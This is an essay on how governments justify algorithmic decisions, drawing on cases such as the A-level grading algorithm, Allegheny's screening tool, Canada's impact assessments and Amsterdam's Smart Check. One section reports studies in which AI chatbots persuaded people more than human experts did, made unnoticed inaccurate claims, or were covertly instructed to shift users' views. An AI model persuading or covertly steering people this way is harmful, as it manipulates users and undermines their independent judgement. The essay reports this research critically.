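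A counterfactual would have been of little use to these students. It might have suggested improving their school grades or rank, which would have put more work on the students the system treated worst. Disclosure would have revealed that class size affected grades, but not whether it should have. Pamuk thinks the most effective explanations connected the outcome to the government's goals of limiting grade inflation and keeping the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. The public could then see which choices had hurt state schools and who had made them.

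It is hard to know how much the explanations contributed. Ofqual had defended the system three days before the results, in *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020). It objected to the word "downgraded", said that teachers had erred towards generosity, and promised to hold every school to the same standard. It also said that most students would receive their teachers' grade or one within a grade of it. That was compatible with lowering nearly two in five grades, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual didn't say which kinds of school would lose most. The protests began only after students had their grades and newspapers had the figures, so evidence of the system's effects probably mattered more than the official defence.

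The protesters changed the system's objective. Ofqual had put consistency with earlier years first and accepted that some students would get less than they deserved. Under the government's new rule, far fewer students did, but far more got top grades. A and A* grades made up 27.6% of the calculated results and 37.7% of the teachers' grades. Nobody could establish which set was more accurate, because the students had not sat the exams.

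### An open system that experts dispute

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports that a child may be in danger. The tool combines records from courts, jails, homelessness services and other agencies into a risk score. A call screener considers the score and decides whether to send an investigator.

The county has been unusually open. It published much of its data and information about its methods, paid for two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the screeners at work. Academics used this access and reached different conclusions. The tool's designers reported in a working paper that the tool had reduced racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant racial bias. Another team found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which had less effect only because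 the screeners mistrusted the predictions. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool discriminates against poor families and those already known to the child welfare system.

Some of these findings may be compatible, because a biased score can still lead to fairer decisions if screeners correct it. But a parent in Pittsburgh can hardly be expected to work that out from academic papers. The designers promised accuracy and equity, which few people would oppose, but Pamuk says county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a public setting where affected families could respond.

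In a public defence of the tool, officials would have had to tell families what the county was prepared to accept. For example, they would have had to say how many needless investigations they would tolerate to find one more child in danger, and whether official records are a fair proxy for harm when poor families deal with public agencies more often than rich ones. A public defence wouldn't have settled whether the tool is biased, which is a factual question.

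### Visas and a government that won't explain

In March 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to news reports, 1,400 visas were revoked in the first month and a half. The State Department at first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It gave the students no evidence and didn't explain how it was using the tool.

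Pamuk considers what each kind of explanation would have added. If the department had told a student that she would have kept her visa had she not posted the phrase "from the river to the sea", other students would have learned to avoid the phrase, making the policy better at suppressing speech. A list of the phrases that counted most might have suggested bias if, for instance, it included verses from the Quran, but experts would have had to work out why the verses were on it.

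To give a system-level justification, the department would have had to say how it defined "terrorist" and "pro-Hamas", whose posts it used to train the tool, and whether it treated all terrorist groups alike. It would also have had to say how many harmless students it was willing to expel for each supporter of terrorism it found. Anyone can understand these questions, but the department did not want to answer them. In Allegheny, officials who cooperated with researchers might well have answered if asked. In the visa case, only a court or a legislature with the power to demand documents could have forced the department to answer.

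### How much governments owe

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue that American law demands two kinds of transparency, neither of which requires anything close to full disclosure. Fishbowl transparency lets people see what the government is doing and what information it holds, while reasoned transparency requires the government to explain why it acted. They argue that an agency can satisfy the duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

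In *Loomis*, the court allowed the use of the secret COMPAS formula because it was satisfied that the defendant could check his own answers and criminal record. A later case suggests that such checks may not always be enough. A Houston school district used a vendor's secret algorithm to rate teachers and dismiss those with poor scores. Nine teachers and their union sued, and in 2017 a federal court let their due process claim go to trial because the scores would otherwise remain "a mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". Coglianese and Lehr point out that a jury could still have sided with the district. Even if the teachers had won, the vendor could have kept its algorithm secret, and the district would have had to find another way to judge teachers.

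Pamuk accepts that automated systems can often meet existing legal standards. In her view the A-level algorithm broke no law, yet the public rejected it. Courts apply existing rules, but a new system creates winners and losers, as a new budget does, and governments have to defend budgets politically. The two sides are close on purpose, design and functioning, which overlap with the third and fourth items on Pamuk's list. They differ more over the fifth, the effects on different groups, and over whether the explanation is for a judge or for the public.

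Some philosophers ask for more explanation than the law does but start from the individual. Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation for each person subject to a decision. Seth Lazar argues that those who design and deploy powerful systems owe people enough reasons for a reasonable person to tell whether they are being governed legitimately, as Abiri (2026) explains in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. Pamuk objects that Lazar's criteria, such as proper authority, clear rules and no discrimination, are procedural, and that the A-level algorithm met them. Reuben Binns starts from public reason, the idea that governments must justify their power with values that nobody could reasonably reject. Pamuk thinks this makes citizens passive, because it measures a justification against an ideal standard instead of letting actual people argue over it.

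The visa policy is a hard case for Pamuk's view. Foreign students can't vote, and a government can give partisan reasons that satisfy its supporters while those students bear all the harm. Binns's standard would reject such reasons no matter how many voters liked them, and Vredenburgh's would give each student a claim to an answer. Pamuk leaves rights violations to the courts, so her proposal needs strong individual rights alongside it. Abiri recommends combining the two. The operator would publish stable principles for the whole system, send a short letter of reasons with any serious decision, and let people challenge the result.

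### When people prefer accuracy

A right to an explanation may also mean using less accurate systems, since the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied how members of the public would make that trade-off. In February 2019, 36 people served on two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Over five days they questioned expert witnesses and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice decision that depended on the risk of reoffending.

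In each case the jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Votes for | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
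|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C (most accurate) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." In recruitment they cared less about accuracy, because they doubted there was a single best person for a job. In criminal justice, 17 of the 36 jurors considered an explanation very important, compared with one juror for kidney transplants. Jurors worried that the data reflected past bias, and wanted people to be able to challenge the decision and discuss it with an officer.

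Jurors also wanted explanations to help rejected applicants and offenders learn how to do better. Pamuk distrusts this use of explanations, but it appealed to people who had thought about the subject for a week. Nobody offered them a system-level justification as an alternative, though they needed part of one to vote, because a juror who prefers system C relies on somebody's measurement of its accuracy.

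The difference between health and justice may be partly due to the witnesses. In the health cases, the juries heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who had had strokes. In the recruitment and criminal justice cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, and simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones. The juries differed on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 people chose system B, while Manchester split evenly.

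Other studies support part of the result. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reached the conclusion in its title through survey experiments in which people set the balance between the two with a slider. Doctors, who may have to answer for a decision afterwards, seem to care more about explanations. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, though they were not asked to give up accuracy for it. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the rules should vary by field, and their juries informed British guidance on explaining AI decisions.

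### Persuasive and false

Officials can give a convincing justification that isn't true. The officials who misled others in government about Robodebt were unlikely to have been more candid with the public. A justification can also mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, a benefits agency might quote its overall ratio of honest claimants to frauds and leave out the higher ratio for the extra cases.

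People are poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss political issues by text with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and fact-checked the conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

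A government also cannot rely on people to notice that an explanation is of the wrong kind. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on automated decisions, in which the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. Someone who has only received counterfactuals may not realise what counterfactuals leave out.

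So somebody with access to the system has to check the justification, which requires disclosure, at least to an auditor. Pamuk's proposal therefore narrows the experts' task, though the public still depends on them. Two auditors from rival parties should agree on whether 350 of a given 500 people were honest, but they would have far more room to choose what to emphasise if they were asked what the model is doing. Value judgements don't need this kind of check, because an auditor can't refute an official who thinks that catching fraud matters more than avoiding payment delays. Voters can disagree with that official and choose someone else.

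### Chatbots as explainers

A chatbot could read the documents behind a justification and help people question it. American federal agencies recently reported 3,611 uses of AI and considered 445 of them high-impact. Few citizens could study the records of even one. Ordinary regulation is already hard to follow. When the government revised its limit on fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

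In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes using AI to make such records understandable. Courts, legislators and citizens could ask it to translate technical passages and find the assumptions that a decision depends on. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in its decisions, covering the system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. A vendor's new default threshold might count as such a change. Judges would give weight to an agency's evaluation only if the agency had audited the system to a set standard. Caputo thinks current technology could do most of this, after testing in each field.

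A chatbot that explains a policy may also persuade people to support it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a public consultation may close within weeks, before the effect has faded.

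Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less persuasion in everyday use. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot, and for eight weeks some people's version argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade, since after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. That share reached 60% only because the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics.

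That result is less reassuring about an agency's own chatbot, because somebody who opens it to ask about the fraud system has already raised the subject. In a smaller test resembling this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. A version instructed to present social media more positively shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, about half the effect of the open argument over basic income. Some of the shift remained three weeks later. An agency could give its chatbot a similar instruction, and users would have no easy way to tell.

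Chatbots also make plain mistakes. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven of them on voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found in a separate test that 12% of answers could have meaningfully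 misled users.

Chatbots can do better on other subjects. When NPR tested them on false stories from foreign propaganda, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election chatbots should ideally draw on a curated, verified database instead of the whole internet. Velez added that critics should consider the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching their options.

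Basing a chatbot's answers on an agency's record would follow the same advice and should prevent many outdated answers, but the answers would still lack whatever the agency left out. A chatbot with access only to Robodebt's published documents could not have told people about the legal advice from 2014. Shorter answers might make a chatbot less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, it was no more persuasive than the human debaters, though people also felt they had learned less.

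It also matters who writes the chatbot's instructions. A parliamentary audit office would have less reason than the agency to flatter the system, and other groups could run their own chatbots on the same dossier. An association of benefit claimants that can't afford a statistician could use a chatbot to search hundreds of pages for the share of flags that were wrong. The association could then check the figure against the source document and take it to a legislator who can demand an answer.

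## Algorithmic impact assessments

Claimants can look up the share of flags that were wrong only if the agency has measured and recorded it. Several governments therefore require agencies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of a system's likely effects, usually before they use the system on real cases. The idea comes from environmental law. A 1969 statute requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and privacy and human rights assessments later followed the same pattern.

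An assessment gives the public some control over a system's objective if officials have to state and defend that objective, affected people can object before launch, and someone can stop the system based on the findings. Publishing the assessment also matters, because outsiders can't use it otherwise.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has had such a rule since 2019, a directive from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government administration. It covers software that departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people. Canada has no general AI law. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), the last attempt to pass one failed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election, and a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 does not cover AI, though it would add some duties on automated decisions.

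The senior official in charge of a programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment. As the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains, staff fill in an online questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before launch, and the department publishes the second set of results. The department must update these results on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk.

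| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The raw impact score is the department's points as a percentage of 169. The type and handling of data can add slightly more to this score than all of the system's effects on people. Staff who don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option, so on the risk questions a department that hasn't investigated a possible harm gets the same score as one that has ruled it out.

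Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80% of those points, "15% is deducted from the raw impact score". A department with fewer than 62 points gets no deduction. The deduction lowers a raw score of 55% to 46.75%, which moves the system from Level III to Level II. A system with a raw score of 60% falls to 51% and stays in Level III.

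The level determines the department's duties. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set out the main ones as follows.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
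| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Must a person make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Even at Level I, the department must also publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, it must also explain a refusal to the person concerned. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, reports that the Treasury Board has since revised the directive and that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

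The deduction allows the system at 55% to refuse people on its own. Otherwise, a person would have to make every final decision and the head of the department would have to approve the launch. There is a case for the deduction, because a department that tests its data and runs a good appeals process has made the system safer. But only 10 of the 77 mitigation points are for consultation, so a department could get none of them and still earn the deduction if it did well enough on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

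No score is high enough to ban a system. At Levels III and IV, a minister or top official can reject a system, but that person belongs to the government that wants it. A department that ignores the directive faces whatever consequences the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the law on public finances. The claimant only has a right to be told about existing ways to challenge the decision.

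### What the published results contain

One of Canada's published assessments covers a model that helps run employment insurance. When information on an old claim changes, officers may have to recalculate the benefit, and the model identifies claims where a recalculation would probably make no difference. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows that the model scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it in Level I. It therefore needed no expert review or public notice. The department explained that officers do the recalculation if a claimant asks about the file, but someone the model wrongly passed over has little reason to ask if they have never heard of it.

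*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies the assessment of a more contentious system, which sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but officers make all refusals and still check every applicant for other grounds of exclusion. The immigration department put the system in Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no". Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer, and many of the supporting documents, including those on bias testing, were not public.

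The expert review of the visa system was more informative. The National Research Council, a federal research body, disclosed that the model was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that people can follow. The council suggested trying more complex models, but the department refused because those would be harder to explain. Canadian officials made this choice between accuracy and explanation in an exchange with technical reviewers. It was much like the choice that the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered.

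To learn how applicants viewed the process, Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Around 5% belonged to groups of posts specifically about visitor visas. One applicant had wanted her parents with her when she gave birth, but after an earlier refusal she was unsure whether to apply again. Others saw the official waiting time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. People who post on Reddit aren't typical, and the posts can't show that the software caused any refusal or delay. But a system that refuses nobody can still affect who waits, and that may be the most important effect for a grandmother who wants to arrive before the birth. The assessment included little about how the sorting changed waiting times.

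Published assessments have helped people who know how to read them. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the immigration lawyer William Tao found an unexpected attachment to the assessment of a system for youth work permits. The attachment analysed the system's effects by gender, age and other characteristics, and showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the system categorised applicants. Tao and other lawyers had previously requested such analyses with little success. Lawyers who read the document can use it to advise many applicants, few of whom would have found it themselves.

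### How many systems departments have assessed

Departments had published 18 assessments by April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The Logic reported that the researcher Joanna Redden had meanwhile found 303 uses of AI by federal bodies in news stories, parliamentary documents and replies to information requests. By August, Kaye counted 22 assessments, nearly half of them for immigration systems.

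The rate at which departments complied is unknown, because nobody has published the number of systems that needed an assessment. The 6% figure is a share of all the systems on Redden's list, but the directive covers only administrative decisions about people. The list also included such things as software that gauged the tone of the tax agency's internal audit reports.

A register the government released in November 2025 comes closer to supplying it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 of its entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appeared in the register. Almost a quarter of entries didn't say what data the system used, and the entries seldom explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. As a result, the register often gives readers too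 little information to challenge a system.

Treasury Board officials told Kaye that the quality of the assessments had improved since 2019 but was still uneven. IT departments had often completed the early ones without help from lawyers or programme specialists, and government departments are not required to work with the Treasury Board team that runs the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted that departments did not have to release expert reviews and that the deadline for publishing an assessment was unclear. The 2023 version of the directive requires departments to publish both before the system starts operating.

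Even a careful assessment covers only the system that officials describe in it. According to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the Public Health Agency published an assessment in October 2021 for the part of ArriveCAN, Canada's pandemic travel app, that recognised proof of vaccination. Eight months later, a new version of the app mistakenly sent about 10,200 fully vaccinated Apple users instructions to quarantine, with warnings of fines of up to C$5,000. The error affected people who had saved a half-finished form and returned to it.

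The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) found that the border agency had run more than 4,500 tests on that version of the app without catching the fault that made it order exempt travellers to stay at home. Human review also missed the fault, because border officers used a separate program that worked out each traveller's status independently and showed these travellers as exempt. The commissioner, acting on a complaint, wanted a person to have to take some positive step before a system could impose anything harmful. The agency at first refused to correct the travellers' records, then announced on the day the commissioner's report went to parliament that it had corrected them.

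### The European Union and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The requirement covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a system, these organisations must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how staff will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

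The organisation sends the results to a national regulator but doesn't need the regulator's approval to start using the system. Public bodies also put a summary in an EU database, though the entries on policing and migration are not public. The act's preamble encourages organisations to involve representatives of affected groups but doesn't require it.

Article 27 sets few requirements about objectives. The organisation must describe a use that fits the system's "intended purpose", which the supplier defines. A city that bought fraud-detection software would have to say how it planned to use the software and which claimants might be harmed, but it would not have to justify its choice of threshold.

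Nobody has to complete one of these assessments yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed the rules for many high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for the systems concerned as 2 December 2027. The Dutch government has already had public bodies try out a similar assessment of its own. It concluded from these pilots that municipalities using the same algorithm needed to share their work, and that it should look into aligning the Dutch version with Article 27 (Government of the Netherlands, 2024).

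An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires American federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI systems before using them. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. Agencies must also test and monitor the system, offer people an appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate.

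The federal memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to apply these practices to their high-impact systems and required them to stop using any system that fell short. That is a stronger sanction than Article 27 provides, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency has to publish a summary of its waivers and a yearly list of its AI uses, but it doesn't have to publish the assessments. A later administration could also withdraw the memorandum without Congress's approval, much as the current administration replaced its predecessor's version after a year.

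Since February 2024, a Connecticut statute has required state agencies to assess an AI system before introducing it, to make sure that it won't cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact, which means worse results for a protected group. If the head of an agency decides that it will, the agency may not introduce the system. An online inventory lists the state's systems and whether each has been assessed. The law is unusually clear about what must stop a system, but it covers only discrimination, so a fraud-detection system that wrongly accused all groups at the same high rate could pass.

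| | Must officials state the objective? | Do affected people have a say? | What does the public see? | Can the assessment stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, in writing | Consultation earns points | The results and expert reviews | Senior officials or ministers can refuse approval at Levels III and IV |
| EU, from December 2027 | Only how they will use the system | Encouraged | A summary, for most public bodies | It needs no approval |
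| US federal agencies | Yes, along with the benefits | Where appropriate | A list of systems and a summary of waivers | Agencies must stop non-compliant uses, but can grant waivers |
| Connecticut agencies | No, the focus is discrimination | No requirement | An inventory | Yes, if the agency's head expects discrimination |

Under all four rules, the organisation that wants the system also assesses it. None of the rules requires officials to defend the objective before a forum that could question them, as a system-level justification would. A Canadian member of parliament could read the visa assessment and summon the immigration minister to a committee, but the directive doesn't provide for this.

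### Who decides what counts as an impact

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes impacts from harms. A harm is something people suffer, while an impact is what an assessor has agreed to measure in its place. Developers, regulators and experts decide what counts as an impact, often without involving the people who would suffer the harm. Because an impact is only a proxy, an organisation can reduce it without reducing the harm.

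The Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses face recognition as an example. A company might promise that accuracy will differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men, but that figure doesn't measure the distress of being repeatedly misrecognised or the money someone loses as a result. Canada's visa assessment has a similar gap, since it rated the effect on rights as slight while applicants were worrying about births and job offers.

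Assessors should still measure, because an agency can't compare two designs without choosing something to compare, and a 10% limit is easier to enforce than a promise to avoid distress. Metcalf and colleagues want the people at risk to help choose the measures. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from Data & Society, the research institute where several of them worked, turns this into ten components for judging any assessment process, including who carries it out, whether the public can see it, and how it leads to redress. Canada's process does fairly well on public access but badly on redress. ArriveCAN's users, for example, got their records corrected through the privacy commissioner rather than through the assessment process.

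The legal scholar Andrew Selbst raises a different problem. Only a system's developer knows enough to assess it properly, so regulators have to rely on the developer, who has a lot of discretion over how thorough the assessment is. Selbst draws on research finding that companies tend to respond to vague laws by creating policies, forms and compliance offices that make them look obedient, and that courts and regulators may come to accept these as proof of compliance. A developer could therefore complete every assessment without changing any of its products.

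Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to choose among job candidates to commission a yearly bias audit and post the results. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that they had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only when a tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the firm is ignoring the law or considers itself exempt. The audits also compare results only by sex and race, so a tool that rejected most disabled applicants could pass.

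Governments do much the same with older kinds of assessment. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* reports that officials often start assessments when there is little room left to consider alternatives, and do the minimum. Much of that evidence comes from academic journals, which the review describes as more critical than other sources.

Selbst still favours assessments. They are meant to make developers think about harm early enough to avoid it, and to leave a record of what they decided and why, which courts, researchers and legislators can use later. The second purpose is easier to achieve. A half-hearted assessment may fail at the first and still give an outsider useful information, as Tao's discovery did in Canada. But the record has to be detailed and available to outsiders, which is a problem for the American federal rule, because it leaves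 the assessments unpublished, and for a questionnaire with only nine long answers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* defends assessments by drawing on the British research institute's experience of designing one for the NHS AI Lab. Companies and researchers who wanted access to a national collection of medical images would first consider possible harms themselves, then discuss them with patients and members of the public in a workshop. A committee would read the assessment before deciding whether to release the images. This answers part of Selbst's objection, because a developer who treated the assessment as a formality might not get the data. It also gives patients a hearing before the decision. But the design depends on a public body controlling something the developer needs, and a city that builds a system from its own records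 doesn't have to ask anybody for them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did build such a system, and it took more care than any of these rules would have required. The city wanted to catch errors and fraud in welfare applications before it paid out money that people would later have to return. Caseworkers already picked out suspicious applications, but many of their investigations found nothing wrong, and an investigation could require applicants to hand over bank statements or have officials visit their homes. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check would help it investigate fewer people, choose them more accurately and treat groups more equally, which were aims at least specific enough to test.

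City staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as their assets, how many addresses they had on file and whether they had claimed benefits before. After the childcare benefits scandal, the city was determined not to discriminate, so it left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The city also chose a type of model that let people see how much each characteristic added to a score. It had consultants examine the system, asked outside critics for comments and described the model in a public register. Later it let reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* examine several versions, and most of what is known about the project comes from their 2025 investigation.

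Although the model did not use nationality, in tests on past cases it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. This was probably because other characteristics were linked to nationality and because the model had learned from caseworkers' earlier choices about whom to investigate. After the team changed how much each past case counted in the training data, the difference between the groups shrank, and the city considered the model fair enough to try out.

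Amsterdam also showed the plans to its Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, their advocates and others that advises the city on welfare policy. The council opposed them. Its members doubted that fraud was common enough to justify scoring every applicant. They feared that the system would treat applicants as suspects, and the childcare scandal had left them with little trust in official assurances about algorithms. They objected to the system's objective, so better bias tests could not have satisfied them. Some of the city's outside advisers had similar doubts, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

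In 2023 Smart Check ran for three months on about 1,600 real applications, alongside the caseworkers' usual method. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although the city had wanted fewer investigations, and it was no better at finding applications with something wrong. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. The team had corrected for a pattern in old investigations that the new applicants didn't follow.

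The city could have adjusted the training data again and run another trial. By then it had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus consultants' fees, and it had no evidence that a new version would behave as predicted. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for welfare on the city's executive, ended the pilot.

Governments rarely drop a system because of their own tests. Amsterdam could do so because it had said in advance what the model was supposed to improve, had tried it on real applications alongside the existing method, and had a politician who was prepared to write off the money. Tests on past cases alone would have misled the city, and Article 27 doesn't require even those. The welfare recipients had much less influence. They got the result they wanted only because the model failed by the city's standards. If it had flagged fewer people and treated the groups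 equally, their objection would have been just as strong, but the city would probably have kept the system.

Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate without the model. It had learned from their earlier choices to flag too many foreigners. Nobody has to complete an impact assessment when caseworkers make these choices themselves.

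## Citizens' assemblies on technical questions

Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city what welfare recipients and their advocates thought of scoring applicants, but nobody asked residents in general. A citizens' assembly puts such a question to a small, randomly selected group of residents, who learn about the issue, deliberate and make recommendations. The members start with about as much knowledge as other voters and finish with a good deal more, so supporters hope to learn what the public would want if it had time to study the subject. Polls can't show this, and Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only a broad idea of how people might judge different proposals for regulating AI.

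### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark's parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to advise it and encourage public debate. The board adapted the American consensus conference, in which medical specialists meet to agree on the merits of a treatment, by replacing the specialists with about 15 lay people. Its first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in farming and industry.

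The board picked a topic that politicians were likely to face soon, and a planning group with specialist knowledge oversaw the briefing material. The board then looked for volunteers, at first through newspaper advertisements and later by writing to a random sample of adults, and chose a panel with a mix of ages, occupations and regions. Over two weekends the panel learned the basics and wrote the questions it wanted answered. It also helped choose the experts. At the conference, which was open to the public, the panel cross-examined the experts and then wrote a report. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but not change its conclusions.

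After the 1987 conference, parliament excluded gene technology in animals from a national research programme. Two years later a panel opposed the general use of radiation to preserve food, and parliament allowed it only for dried spices. Politicians may already have favoured these decisions, so the cases don't show how much the panels mattered. The state stopped funding the board in the early 2010s, and a private foundation took over its work.

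A panel of fifteen people can't represent a country statistically. The Danish format relied instead on letting the panel control the questions, which made it hard for the organisers to keep an awkward subject off the agenda.

### Who can steer an assembly

Later assemblies are usually larger and choose their members by lottery. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The university's AI centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed the process.

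Whoever writes the question has the first chance to influence the answer. A narrow question produces advice officials can use, but it may rule out the objection members most want to make. The Swiss organisers left the subject open, and the members chose five issues, from the role of the state to the labelling of work made by people. That gave them a lot of freedom, but it also meant they discussed no particular system.

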